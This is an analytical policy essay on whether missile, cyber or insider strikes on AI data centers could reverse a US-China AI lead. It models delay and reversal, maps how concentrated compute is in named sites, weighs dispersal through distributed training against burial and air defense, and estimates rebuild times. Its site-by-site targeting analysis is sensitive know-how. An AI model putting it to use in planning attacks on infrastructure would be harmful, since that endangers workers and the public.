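# Whether Disabling Strikes on AI Compute or Model Weights Can Decide a Capability Contest

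## What a disabling strike would have to achieve

A disabling strike on AI is a limited attack, by missile, hacking or an insider, that one state carries out to stop a rival's AI work without fighting a general war. States have an interest in such strikes because of a capability contest, mainly between the United States and China, in which each side tries to reach or keep more capable AI than the other. The leading AI companies openly aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that handles most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Some researchers expect AGI to be followed by superintelligence, AI far better than any human at nearly everything. A government that thinks the first country to build such systems will dominate the others has a reason to slow its rivals down as well as to speed up its own work.

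Data centers in the Gulf, Russia and Ukraine came under attack in 2026. But a strike on a data center does not necessarily change who leads in AI. How close it comes to doing so depends on what the rival's AI relies on.

### The assets behind a model

Most attention goes to compute, the processing power of AI chips, which analysts measure in chips, megawatts of electricity or operations. A cluster is a large number of chips, usually at one site, linked closely enough to work on one task. Compute also depends on a long supply chain. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, writes in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that American firms such as Nvidia produce most advanced AI chips in partnership with TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in Korea and ASML in the Netherlands. A large cluster also draws so much electricity that power plants, grid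 connections and cooling equipment are potential targets.

The other assets are less tangible. Model weights are the learned numbers that, together with the software that runs them, make up the trained model. They are stored in a file that anyone with access can copy. Data are the text, code, images and practice tasks from which the model learns. Algorithms are the methods for designing the network, training it and saving computation. Some of that knowledge is written in code, and the rest is known only to the staff, the researchers and engineers who remember what has already failed.

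To train a model, the staff choose a design, collect data, and start with weights that are roughly random numbers. The cluster feeds the network a stretch of text, and the network predicts what comes next. The training algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Thousands of chips repeat this over an enormous body of text for weeks or months. They usually sit close together because they constantly exchange results. In a later stage of training, the model attempts tasks such as writing a program, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Once training ends, the staff can copy the weights to chips at other sites, which run the model for users or researchers. Running the model is called inference, and the number of chips available for it limits how many copies can work at once.

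*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sorts these assets into inputs (chips and research ideas) and outputs (the weights and the AI systems themselves). It ranks compute well above the other inputs, stating that leading companies spend the vast majority of their money on it, far more than on researchers or data. It also cites a correlation of over 95 percent between the compute behind a model and its results on standard benchmarks. This is a good reason to look at compute first, but it is weaker evidence about strikes, because a correlation across finished models doesn't show how a laboratory would cope after losing half of its chips. Brundage points out that algorithmic insights let a developer get more from the same hardware, so a rival with good methods may lose a smaller share of its capability than of its chips.

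### Two contests

The phrase "AI race" covers several rivalries. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, the defense analysts Kahl and Mitre count five between the United States and China, and they distinguish the race to innovate from the race to bring AI into national security organizations. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) says that the United States tends to define the competition as a race to AGI, and that who is ahead may depend on the definition.

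A disabling strike could delay a country's development of more capable AI systems or disrupt its use of existing ones in a war, and doing one does not necessarily do the other. Suppose an army relies on a finished model to sort intelligence reports. An attack on the data centers that run the model could leave commanders without it for days, which may matter a great deal in a short war. But if the country is training its next model elsewhere, that model would still be finished on schedule. If the attacker destroyed the training cluster instead, the next model would be late, perhaps by many months, but the army could keep using the models already in service and fight as well as before.

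*AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes attacks on data centers that train or run military AI as plausible and compares the situation to the target lists of the Cold War. That is a reasonable expectation about what states might hit in a war, but it leaves open how the attacks would affect the longer contest over capability.

The line blurs in one place, because AI systems now do some of the work of building AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the role of coding agents in AI engineering as crucial. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine an extreme case in which 10,000 copies of an AI researcher each work at 100 times human pace. Those copies would run on inference chips, so a data center that trains nothing could still be central to the development race. An attacker would need to know what the copies inside were working on.

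### How the idea entered public debate

The idea reached a wide public in March 2023, when TIME published *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He called for an end to all large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wanted states to track every sale of GPUs, the main type of AI chip. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also told readers not to frame any of this as a conflict between national interests. Vice covered the article under the headline *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*.

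Two years later the same sort of attack appeared in an argument based entirely on national interests. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had recommended a program on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. In March 2025 Hendrycks (an AI safety researcher), Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI) replied that China would not sit idle while such a project succeeded. They proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, if necessary by physical attack. Strikes have since become familiar in war-game stories. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that the scenario *AI 2027* includes contingency plans for hitting data centers and chip factories.

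Yudkowsky wanted nobody to build superintelligence, and Hendrycks and colleagues hoped for a standoff that would postpone it. Neither proposal was meant to help the attacker overtake its target. A state that strikes to get ahead has a different goal, so it needs a different measure of success.

### A test for reversing the lead

Take one capability, such as AI that can do research without human help, and two countries trying to reach it. Left alone, the rival needs R months and the attacker needs A. The attacker is behind, so A is larger than R, and the rival's lead is A − R. A strike delays the rival by D months. It also costs the attacker S months, through retaliation against its own data centers and through damage that both sides share, for instance when a common supplier stops deliveries. The order of arrival reverses only if

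R + D > A + S.

Equivalently, the delay to the rival minus the delay to the attacker must exceed the lead (D − S > A − R).

Suppose the rival is 12 months from the capability (R), the attacker is 20 months from it (A), and a strike would delay the rival by 14 months (D). These numbers are invented to show how the test works. If the strike doesn't delay the attacker, the attacker arrives at month 20 and the rival at month 26, so an eight-month deficit becomes a six-month lead. If retaliation and shared damage delay the attacker by ten months, it arrives at month 30, four months after the rival, even though the strike worked. The attacker finishes first only if its own delay is less than six months.

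| Case | D | S | Rival arrives | Attacker arrives | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No strike | 0 | 0 | 12 | 20 | Rival, by 8 months |
| Strike at no cost to the attacker | 14 | 0 | 26 | 20 | Attacker, by 6 months |
| Strike with retaliation and shared damage | 14 | 10 | 26 | 30 | Rival, by 4 months |
| Strike that halves the rival's pace for 14 months | 7 | 0 | 19 | 20 | Rival, by 1 month |

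The last row is there because D is easy to overestimate. D is how long the strike delays the rival in reaching the capability, which can be much shorter than the time it takes to rebuild what was destroyed. Suppose a strike removes half of the rival's compute for 14 months and, as a crude assumption, progress is proportional to compute. The rival does seven months' work in those 14 months and then resumes at full speed. It reaches the capability seven months later than it would have, but still first, even though the attacker lost nothing.

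A country may also have more than one serious project. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that several corporate efforts on the scale of a "Manhattan Project" are already under way. The rival's arrival date then depends on which of its projects finishes first after the strike. If the attacker wrecks the leading project while a second company is two months behind, D is about two months at most. The attacker could also overtake its rival and still finish behind a third country.

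Whether a strike can reverse a lead depends as much on the size of the lead as on the damage. CFR reports an estimate by David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, that China is not years behind the United States. A short lead takes less delay to reverse, but the striker's own delay (S) counts as much as the target's (D). If a strike delayed both sides equally, even a three-month lead would remain, and the same side would arrive first.

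An attacker would have to estimate all four quantities beforehand. Rendall and colleagues warn that AI can't be counted as easily as planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. The attacker may even misjudge its own project. If that project needs 27 months rather than 20, the free strike in the example fails, because the rival finishes in 26. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from MIRI, lists some 400 open questions, including how long a country would need to produce AI chips domestically, build a data center or reach a given level of capability. Anyone estimating R, A and D would need those times.

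### Delay, reversal and denial

People who say that a strike would "work" may mean that it would cause delay, reversal or denial. Delay, the easiest to achieve, means that the rival reaches the capability later than it otherwise would have, so any D above zero counts. Reversal means that an attacker who was behind reaches the capability first, which requires a delay large enough to pass the test above. Denial means that the rival cannot reach the capability for as long as the attacker chooses to prevent it. To achieve denial, the attacker must either destroy something the rival cannot replace or strike again each time the rival recovers.

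The three are not successive steps. An attacker can reverse the lead with one well-timed strike even if its rival still reaches the capability six months later. It can also deny its rival the capability without ever reaching it itself. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* distinguishes two corresponding motives for going to war, securing the advantages of AGI for oneself and keeping them from a rival. A state with only the second motive can ignore A, but it has to consider R + D and whether it can bear S.

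Delay alone may be useful if the attacker wants time to negotiate or expects a war to end before the rival recovers. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) describes delay as the most likely result of sabotage. But evidence of delay is often presented as evidence of denial. A one-day fire that closes a data center for a year is evidence only of delay until someone compares that year with the lead.

### Whether arriving first is enough

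A strike that passes the test determines only who arrives first. It decides the contest only if arriving first by that margin, six months in the example, also brings a lasting advantage. In their account of a US national project, Barnett and Scher treat keeping a lead over other countries and converting that lead into a decisive advantage as separate challenges.

The case for a lasting advantage depends on how fast automated AI research could go. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that even at only ten times today's pace, it could fit a decade of progress into a year. A six-month lead would then equal five years of development at today's pace, and they think the advantage might persist for years or indefinitely. It could take the form of what they call subnuclear dominance, in which a state could subdue its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyberweapon that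 disables critical infrastructure. It could also take the form of a strategic monopoly, in which the state could negate its adversaries' nuclear deterrent as well.

James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the Perry World House volume, doubts that better drones or missile defenses would let a state take much territory from a nuclear-armed one. Invading such a state is dangerous, however good the invader's drones, as long as the defender can destroy some of the invader's cities. Even excellent missile defenses would leave other ways to deliver a nuclear weapon, such as smuggling. Fearon also argues that six months is a short time to turn a brilliant design for a drone swarm into a usable force, because the design still has to pass through factories, production processes and thousands of decisions inside a military.

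Jackson (2026), in the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, approaches the same problem through economics. He argues that reaching advanced AI first only starts a stream of benefits, which accumulate slowly and which accidents and disruption partly offset. A country that adopts the technology later and manages it better could overtake the one that reached it first. Rendall and colleagues also mention the view that espionage would make any lead short-lived. Two of them had already concluded, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), that a decisive advantage is less likely than advocates of racing tend to assume.

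Much of this disagreement is about how fast AI would improve once it did its own research, which nobody has observed at full scale. Fearon's is the strongest sceptical argument when both sides have nuclear weapons that can survive a first strike. It gives little reassurance to a country without such weapons, and it does not rule out large economic gains for whoever is first. Rendall and colleagues object to his broader doubts about defining superintelligence, arguing that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They also note that fear of a first strike, even if unjustified, can make states quick to use force in a crisis. A government could therefore pass the test and incur the full cost S over an advantage that never existed.

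## How concentrated AI computing power is, and what dispersal and hardening cost

How long a strike delays a rival depends partly on how much of the rival's compute the attacker can reach at once. An attack on one site could stop the work if that site held all the compute, but it would remove only one percent if a hundred sites held equal shares. The real distribution lies between these extremes, and it differs considerably depending on whether we consider the world, a country or a single laboratory.

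### Who owns the chips and who uses them

The most detailed public figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development. Because chips differ in speed, Epoch measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same amount. It estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, or some 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That implies a world total of about 20 million. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, or about 1 million.

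China's real share is probably larger, because Epoch leaves out smuggled chips and the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch doubts that smuggling comes close to closing the gap. MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), a bank's research note that relays data from Epoch and the Federal Reserve, gives the United States about 75 percent and China 15 percent. Epoch's own estimate is better documented, but it counts chips by owner, not location, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that American companies often build data centers in other countries. How the chips are used is even harder to trace. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses its compute without something like a rule requiring suppliers to identify their customers.

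The companies that train the leading models often don't own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Together, these five leading American laboratories used roughly 30 percent of the world's AI compute, so an attacker who hit AI data centers at random would mostly miss their work.

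### What the largest sites hold

By late November 2026, Epoch AI had estimates for 99 AI data centers with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, meaning the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware. The largest had 1,246 megawatts, about 8 percent of that total. The five largest, all in the United States, had 28 percent.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that those 99 sites held 46 percent of global AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. On the central estimate, destroying all 99 would leave more than half of the world's AI compute intact. If no untracked site is as big as the top five, those five hold about 13 percent of the world's AI compute, with a range of 8 to 22 percent given the uncertainty about coverage. This calculation uses power as a stand-in for compute, which probably understates the share of the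 newest sites because newer chips do more work per watt.

A single laboratory can depend on one site far more heavily than the world as a whole does. At the end of 2025, the largest tracked site held about 470,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's count, a little over 2 percent of the world total. Epoch lists Anthropic as the site's only user. If that is right, the site supplied about 40 percent of the company's compute.

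| What is measured | Share |
|---|---|
| Largest site, of the power Epoch tracks (November 2026) | 8% |
| Five largest sites, of the power Epoch tracks (November 2026) | 28% |
| Five largest sites, of world AI compute (late 2026, rough) | 13% (8–22%) |
| Largest site, of world AI compute (end of 2025) | 2% |
| The same site, of the compute Anthropic used (end of 2025) | 40% (27–56%) |

The last row matters most for a strike meant to change who leads. But the country's other laboratories would carry on, except any that share the building, as some do. SpaceX rents part of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, so losing one of its sites could set back more than one project without stopping any of them.

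Countries with less compute may depend more on a few sites. Epoch's records show one Alibaba data center with about 130,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026. That is tiny by American standards but about an eighth of all the compute Epoch attributes to Chinese companies at the end of 2025. The true fraction is smaller if smuggled chips add much to the Chinese total. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that a large Huawei site has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the biggest American one. Russia depends even more on a few sites. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that all three of Yandex's supercomputers were in data centers that Ukraine struck in October 2026.

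All of these numbers are rough and change quickly. Epoch says its power estimate for a site is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) listed the site that now ranks first in second place, at 946 megawatts, only weeks before the 1,246-megawatt figure appeared. Data centers below 100 megawatts are hard to find and could add up to a lot of compute, and most of the sites Epoch tracks are American. The public data therefore describe the largest American sites fairly well but are a poor guide to how much compute China could keep running after losing its largest sites.

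### Why compute gathers in large, visible sites

Training chips constantly exchange data, which favors short connections because they carry far more than long ones. Power and cooling also favor large new sites. A rack of AI chips draws 30 to 250 kilowatts, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, and any rack above 100 kilowatts needs liquid cooling. Older data centers, whose racks typically draw 5 to 15 kilowatts, can't take this equipment unless they are rebuilt. A company that wants a gigawatt for AI therefore has to build a new site where a utility can supply the electricity. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute in 2026, report that companies plan to build 67 percent of new American facilities in rural areas, where energy is cheaper.

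Every additional location needs its own power contract, grid connection and permits for construction, water and air quality. A company building ten 100-megawatt sites has to complete ten sets of negotiations, any of which may stall, and ten communities may object. *AI Sovereignty* adds that a foreign government could amplify local objections to the data centers and to the power and water projects that serve them. Building one large campus instead avoids much of this. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Epoch expects one American campus to reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

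Sites of this size are hard to hide. Epoch finds them through news reports, permits, company statements and commercial satellite images, in which the cooling and electrical equipment usually stands out. A government with its own reconnaissance satellites should do at least as well. It would have more trouble learning what goes on inside, because contracts between AI laboratories and their landlords are often secret and one campus can run many unrelated jobs. An attacker may therefore know where a data center is without knowing whose model, if any, is training there.

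Owners also cannot move a data center when a threat appears. In the same Council on Foreign Relations article, Connor Martin contrasts data centers with the B-1 bombers that the United States relocated from Britain in October 2026. He argues that data centers are hard to defend because they are big and immobile, and hard to replace because they take a lot of money and labor to build.

### Training one model at several sites

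Losing one location would matter less if the work could continue at many others. This is difficult because the locations have to exchange results, as a single training step illustrates.

Suppose several groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model. Each group reads its own batch of text and calculates a gradient, a list with one number per weight showing how to change that weight to reduce the error. The groups then average their gradients, and each applies the same average before the next step begins, so all the copies stay identical. Traffic within a group is even heavier, because a large model doesn't fit on one chip. The chips split each layer of the network among themselves and pass partial results back and forth many times per step. Distant sites can share the averaging, but the traffic within a group has to stay inside a building, so each site still needs a large cluster of its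 own.

Take a model with a trillion weights. At two bytes per number, its gradient fills two terabytes. If a step takes ten seconds and every site must send a full gradient in that time, each needs a connection of about 1.6 terabits per second. On a slower connection the chips sit idle until the averaging finishes. (The numbers are illustrative, and engineers can compress the gradient or send parts of it while the chips are still calculating.)

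A company that controls several large data centers and can pay for very fast connections between them can train a frontier model across more than one site. Google's technical report on its first Gemini models described training across several data centers in 2023, and OpenAI said when it launched GPT-4.5 in February 2025 that it had trained the model at multiple data centers at once. Neither account gives a figure for how much the distance between sites slowed training.

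DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, needs much less from the network. Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced it in 2023. It works as follows:

1. Every site starts from the same copy of the weights.
2. Each site trains alone on its own share of the data for a few hundred steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site calculates how far its weights have moved since the start of the round.
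4. The sites average these changes and apply the average to the shared copy, with some momentum from earlier rounds so that the direction doesn't swing about.
5. Every site downloads the new shared copy and starts again.

With 500 steps between exchanges, the sites in the example would communicate about once every 83 minutes. Spreading the traffic evenly over that time would reduce it from 1.6 terabits per second to about 3.2 gigabits per second. In the original experiments, which used small language models, eight groups of chips that communicated 500 times less often matched the results of ordinary synchronized training.

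Training across separate sites can lose efficiency in two ways. Chips may wait for the network, which DiLoCo largely prevents. The copies of the model also drift apart while they train separately, and averaging them may produce a worse model than training them together would have. A longer interval between exchanges reduces network traffic but allows more drift. The share of time the chips were busy, even if it is 95 percent, reflects only the waiting, so it can miss the more important loss in model quality.

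Prime Intellect, a company that works on decentralized training, provided one of the early public measurements. In late 2024 it used a version of DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on machines spread across three continents. The chips were busy 83 to 96 percent of the time, depending on how far apart the machines were, which implies that they lost 4 to 17 percent of their time to waiting. But the run used only about a hundred chips at once, and Vogt and Kollars describe training clusters of more than 100,000. The result shows that the method works over long distances, but not how much time would be lost at a thousand times the scale.

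China may be trying something similar with a national network. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post by an infrastructure vendor, repeats a claim that a research network linking 40 Chinese cities, activated in December 2025, reaches 98 percent of the efficiency of a single data center. Without a published training run, it is unclear what the percentage measures, and it could describe the performance of the network itself, so the claim is best treated as a sign of what China wants to build.

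A country that fears a strike has to consider the effect of losing a site as well as the average training speed. Ordinary synchronized training stops when a site is destroyed because the surviving sites need its gradient to continue, and engineers have to rearrange the job and restart it from a saved copy. Under DiLoCo, each surviving site already has the shared weights from the last exchange. If the software lets the others continue, the project loses the destroyed site's future capacity and its work since that exchange, which is at most 83 minutes in the example. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google on this kind of resilience. The work need not have a military purpose, since chips fail all the time in a cluster of this size.

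Much of a laboratory's other work is easier to spread out. In the later stage of training, when the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, the chips running the attempts don't have to communicate with each other. They only need to receive updated weights occasionally and send back results. Experiments on new methods can also run separately. Epoch estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. A strike on the site of a final run would set the laboratory back, but much of the research behind the next model could continue elsewhere.

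### Whether dispersal defeats a strike

The example from the previous section can show what dispersal buys. The rival was 12 months from the capability and the attacker 20 months from it, and a destroyed site took 14 months to restore. Suppose that progress is proportional to compute, as before, and that the strike comes at the start. Let e be the fraction of speed that the rival gives up by dispersing, and s the fraction of its compute that the attacker destroys. If the rival still has work to do when the sites return, it arrives after

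12 / (1 − e) + 14s months.

The first term includes the cost of dispersal, which the rival bears whether or not anyone attacks. The second is the damage from the strike. The table is based on an optimistic loss of 5 percent and a strike in which the attacker loses nothing.

| Rival's arrangement | Sites destroyed | Rival arrives (months) | First (attacker arrives at 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site | 0 | 12.0 | Rival |
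| One site | 1 | 26.0 | Attacker |
| Ten equal sites | 0 | 12.6 | Rival |
| Ten equal sites | 1 | 14.0 | Rival |
| Ten equal sites | 5 | 19.6 | Rival, narrowly |
| Ten equal sites | 6 | 21.0 | Attacker |

Dispersal raises the number of sites that the attacker must destroy from one to six. A state with enough missiles could in principle still hit all ten sites, but six simultaneous attacks on a major power's territory are much harder to present as a limited act than one, and they give more warning if some fail or arrive late. The attacker must also keep all six sites out of service for 14 months. If three of them recovered in half that time, the rival would arrive at about month 19 and stay ahead.

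Real laboratories fall somewhere between the two arrangements. On the same assumptions, one that lost 40 percent of its compute for 14 months would be delayed by 5.6 months. That delay would reverse a three-month lead but not an eight-month one.

Dispersal is worth the lost speed only if an attack is likely enough. A 5 percent loss of speed delays the defender by 0.6 months whether or not an attack comes. If the attacker would destroy only one site, dispersed or not, dispersal saves 12.6 months when an attack comes. It therefore reduces the expected delay once the chance of an attack exceeds 5 percent. With a 17 percent loss, the worst figure from INTELLECT-1, the threshold rises to about 20 percent. A government could reasonably put the risk of a missile strike on its home territory below that and keep building giant campuses.

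The length of the lead also matters. If the attacker were 13 months from the capability instead of 20, a 17 percent loss would delay its rival's arrival to 14.5 months, and the attacker would get there first without striking. The country with the narrowest lead has the most to fear from a well-timed strike, but it is also the most likely to lose its lead by slowing itself down.

Dispersal does little to protect against a failure in something all the sites share. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) attributes more than 6.5 million website outages to one fault at an Amazon data center in northern Virginia in October 2025. Copies of a training project in ten places may likewise run the same software or depend on the same power grid, so a hacker who reached what they share could disrupt them all. Spreading sites across countries adds a political risk. Vogt and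 Kollars suggest that in a wider conflict Beijing could use diplomatic pressure to deny American companies access to their data centers in Johor, Malaysia.

Dispersal has already worked in war for services that run finished software. The Foreign Policy Research Institute reports that when Russian missiles hit Ukraine's command infrastructure, Kyiv moved its intelligence and targeting data to cloud systems and kept operating with little disruption. AI training is harder to protect this way because the surviving sites need scarce AI chips as well as a copy of the data.

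*Against racing to AGI* argues that better algorithms, better hardware and progress in distributed training will eventually make big data centers unnecessary for going beyond today's frontier. This is a strong argument against permanent denial, because an attacker would have to find and destroy ever smaller sites. It is a weaker argument against reversal, because by the time a modest network of sites can go beyond the 2026 frontier, a country with intact large clusters may be well past that point.

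### Burial, air defense and distance

A state could also protect the sites it has, though Hendrycks and colleagues think the prospects are poor. They argue that no one can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles, so the only serious protection is to build deep underground. They estimate that this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise a project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would be difficult, and expanding it tenfold later would be prohibitively hard. An insider or a hacker could still sabotage the project, perhaps during the long construction period, and a rival could threaten something other than the data center.

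Time is a bigger problem than money. Epoch finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Hendrycks and colleagues say building underground takes three to five times as long, so a site that took 18 months above ground would take 4.5 to 7.5 years below it. Suppose the computing power of the largest site only doubled each year, which is slower than it grows now. A bunker planned to match the largest site, but finished three years later than an ordinary site, would then have an eighth of the largest site's computing power and be too small to compete.

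Hendrycks and colleagues offer no engineering study for the multiple or the cost, and their conclusion suits their wider proposal, MAIM, which works only if data centers remain vulnerable. They recommend formal understandings against fortifying data centers. Their case is also weaker if training across several sites works well. They concede that smaller underground facilities are easier to cool. A country that could train across ten of them could expand by digging an eleventh. It wouldn't have to put the world's largest supercomputer under a mountain, though it would pay for both burial and dispersal.

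Other writers want active defenses for the sites above ground. The Foreign Policy Research Institute proposes that Washington designate the most important clusters as "National Compute Nodes". These would get physical defenses comparable to those of strategic ports and air bases, and priority for transformers, fiber routes and electricity. The military would rehearse losing them in war games. The institute also calls for spreading data centers across regions so that no single disaster or attack paralyzes the country. Vogt and Kollars write that if much of the economy comes to depend on a few dozen of the coming "megacampuses", defense planners will have to consider sabotage, hacking and conventional strikes.

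Neither article says what the defenses would cost, which weapons they could stop, or which existing bases they would be taken from. Defending a site from slow drones is easier than defending it from the hypersonic missiles that worry Hendrycks and colleagues, so air defenses that would have helped in the Gulf in 2026 might do very little in a war between the United States and China.

Dispersal also makes air defense more expensive relative to what it protects. At Epoch's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the largest current site costs about $47 billion and a 100-megawatt site about $3.8 billion. If defending either one cost $1 billion (an invented figure), the defense would add 2 percent to the cost of the large site and 26 percent to that of the small one. This gives a state that relies on air defense a reason to concentrate its compute, and a state that relies on dispersal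 will leave most of its sites undefended. The Foreign Policy Research Institute recommends both approaches without discussing the conflict between them.

Distance is the cheapest protection, and the United States and China already have it. Vogt and Kollars expect most American and Chinese data centers to stay within their home countries, safe from all but the most aggressive strategic attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues favor remote sites to keep cities out of the line of fire, but an attack that would kill fewer civilians could be easier to order. The main deterrent would then be the retaliation that would follow a strike on a nuclear power's home territory. That threat gives much less protection to a data center that an American or Chinese company builds in the Gulf.

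## How fast destroyed computing power is replaced

A country's computing power grows so fast that, on recent trends, about nine-tenths of the chips it will own in two years don't exist yet. The examples so far left out this growth and treated computing power as a fixed amount that drops after a strike and returns when the destroyed site reopens. An attacker can destroy only chips that are already installed, so how long a strike delays the country depends heavily on whether new chips keep arriving.

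### Two paths after a strike

Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the world's stock of AI compute had been doubling about every seven months since 2022, the same pace at which the record for a single site had grown. Suppose a country has 100 units of compute and its stock grows at that rate. Without an attack, it would have 200 units after seven months and 400 after fourteen. If an attacker destroyed 90 units now, 10 would remain.

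The country has 10 units after the strike. If new chips arrive on the old schedule, it adds 100 units in the first seven months and 200 in the next seven, which brings it to 110 units and then 310, but it never replaces the destroyed chips. Without the strike it would have had 110 units after about one month, so at month seven it is six months behind.

The general formula follows from the same comparison. Let T be the doubling time, f the fraction destroyed and t the time since the strike. As a multiple of the original stock, the country would have had 2^(t/T) without the strike and has 2^(t/T) − f with it. Its lag L is how much earlier it would have reached the same stock if nobody had attacked:

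2^((t − L)/T) = 2^(t/T) − f

Dividing both sides by 2^(t/T) and taking logarithms gives

L = −T·log2(1 − f·2^(−t/T)).

The lag shrinks because f is a fraction of the old stock, which becomes a smaller and smaller part of the total.

Growth may instead depend on the stock that survived. For example, a company might buy its next chips with the earnings from its present ones. The country then goes from 10 units to 20 and then 40, and its lag stays at −T·log2(1 − f). The lag is the same if chips arrive on schedule but the attacker keeps destroying 90 percent of them.

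| Time since a strike that destroys 90% | Lag if chips arrive on the old schedule | Same, with T = 7 months | Lag if growth depends on the surviving stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 3.3T | 23 months | 23 months |
| 7 months | 0.86T | 6 months | 23 months |
| 14 months | 0.37T | 2.6 months | 23 months |
| 21 months | 0.17T | 1.2 months | 23 months |

A country makes up its losses sooner when compute grows faster. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* discusses a scenario in which compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year in the early 2030s, doubling about every five months. At that rate, the lag after 14 months would be about one month. If the stock doubled only once a year, a country that lost 90 percent of its compute would still be ten months behind after a year.

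A strike may also interrupt construction. If nothing new comes online for p months and the old schedule then resumes, the lag is p plus the first formula, with t counted from the end of the interruption. Over time, the lag shrinks toward p. The interruption can therefore easily matter more than the destruction. A country that loses 90 percent of its chips but keeps building is less than three months behind after 14 months, while a country that loses no chips but stops building for a year stays a year behind unless it later builds faster than it had planned.

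### Construction, equipment and chips

Epoch found that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, which gives a rough upper estimate for rebuilding from scratch, at least in peacetime. The fastest known build is the first Colossus cluster in Memphis, with 100,000 chips, which Elon Musk's company xAI said took 122 days in 2024. xAI put the chips in an existing factory building and used gas turbines on site while it waited for more electricity from the grid. Neither figure includes the time crews would need after an attack to clear the site and find out which equipment still works.

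Power is often the slowest part of rebuilding. In 2025 the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average American wait for a large power transformer at 128 weeks, about two and a half years. A company that had to wait its turn would be out of action for longer than it takes to construct the building. But a government could move the company to the front of the queue by delaying another customer, and the operator might use generators or a grid connection meant for another project. The wait for one new transformer is therefore a poor estimate of how long a country would take to recover.

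The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, modeled the finances of an American data center and found that doubling the price of electricity would cost it less than opening a year late. Moderate tariffs on servers would cost about a third as much as the delay. An owner who lost a site would therefore have good reason to pay more for power or equipment that arrived sooner.

In the same model, computing equipment accounts for the large majority of a data center's capital cost, and it costs about the same everywhere. This makes compute fairly mobile. A company that can no longer build in one country can send its next chips to another if a building with enough power and cooling is ready there. Most older data centers do not qualify. The owner of the chips and the country that hosts them may therefore recover at very different speeds. The Carnegie Endowment calculates that the United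 Arab Emirates would drop to fourth in its ranking of countries if war delayed Emirati projects by a year and a half. An American company with planned sites there could lose much less time by sending the chips to the United States instead.

Chips take several months to make, but buyers usually order well ahead, so keeping to the old schedule requires only that suppliers deliver existing orders. That is plausible for the United States as long as the factories in Taiwan keep working. China relies on domestic chips, permitted imports and smuggling, so a determined supplier state could slow its recovery without another attack. Russia is worse off. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Ukraine hit Yandex's data centers in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers, and export controls prevent Yandex from ordering replacements from Nvidia.

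The old schedule is also somewhat optimistic for the United States. Much of the planned growth is new buildings on existing campuses, so a strike on the largest sites could remove some of next year's compute along with this year's. Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, describes money and physical limits as the only real constraints on the AI race. If electricity and skilled workers already limit how fast companies build, repairs will compete with new projects for both.

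### Who would pay

A company that has the land, power and chips to rebuild might still decide not to. A one-gigawatt data center costs tens of billions of dollars, and ordinary property insurance excludes war. The original lenders may refuse to finance a replacement now that a foreign military has shown it can destroy one.

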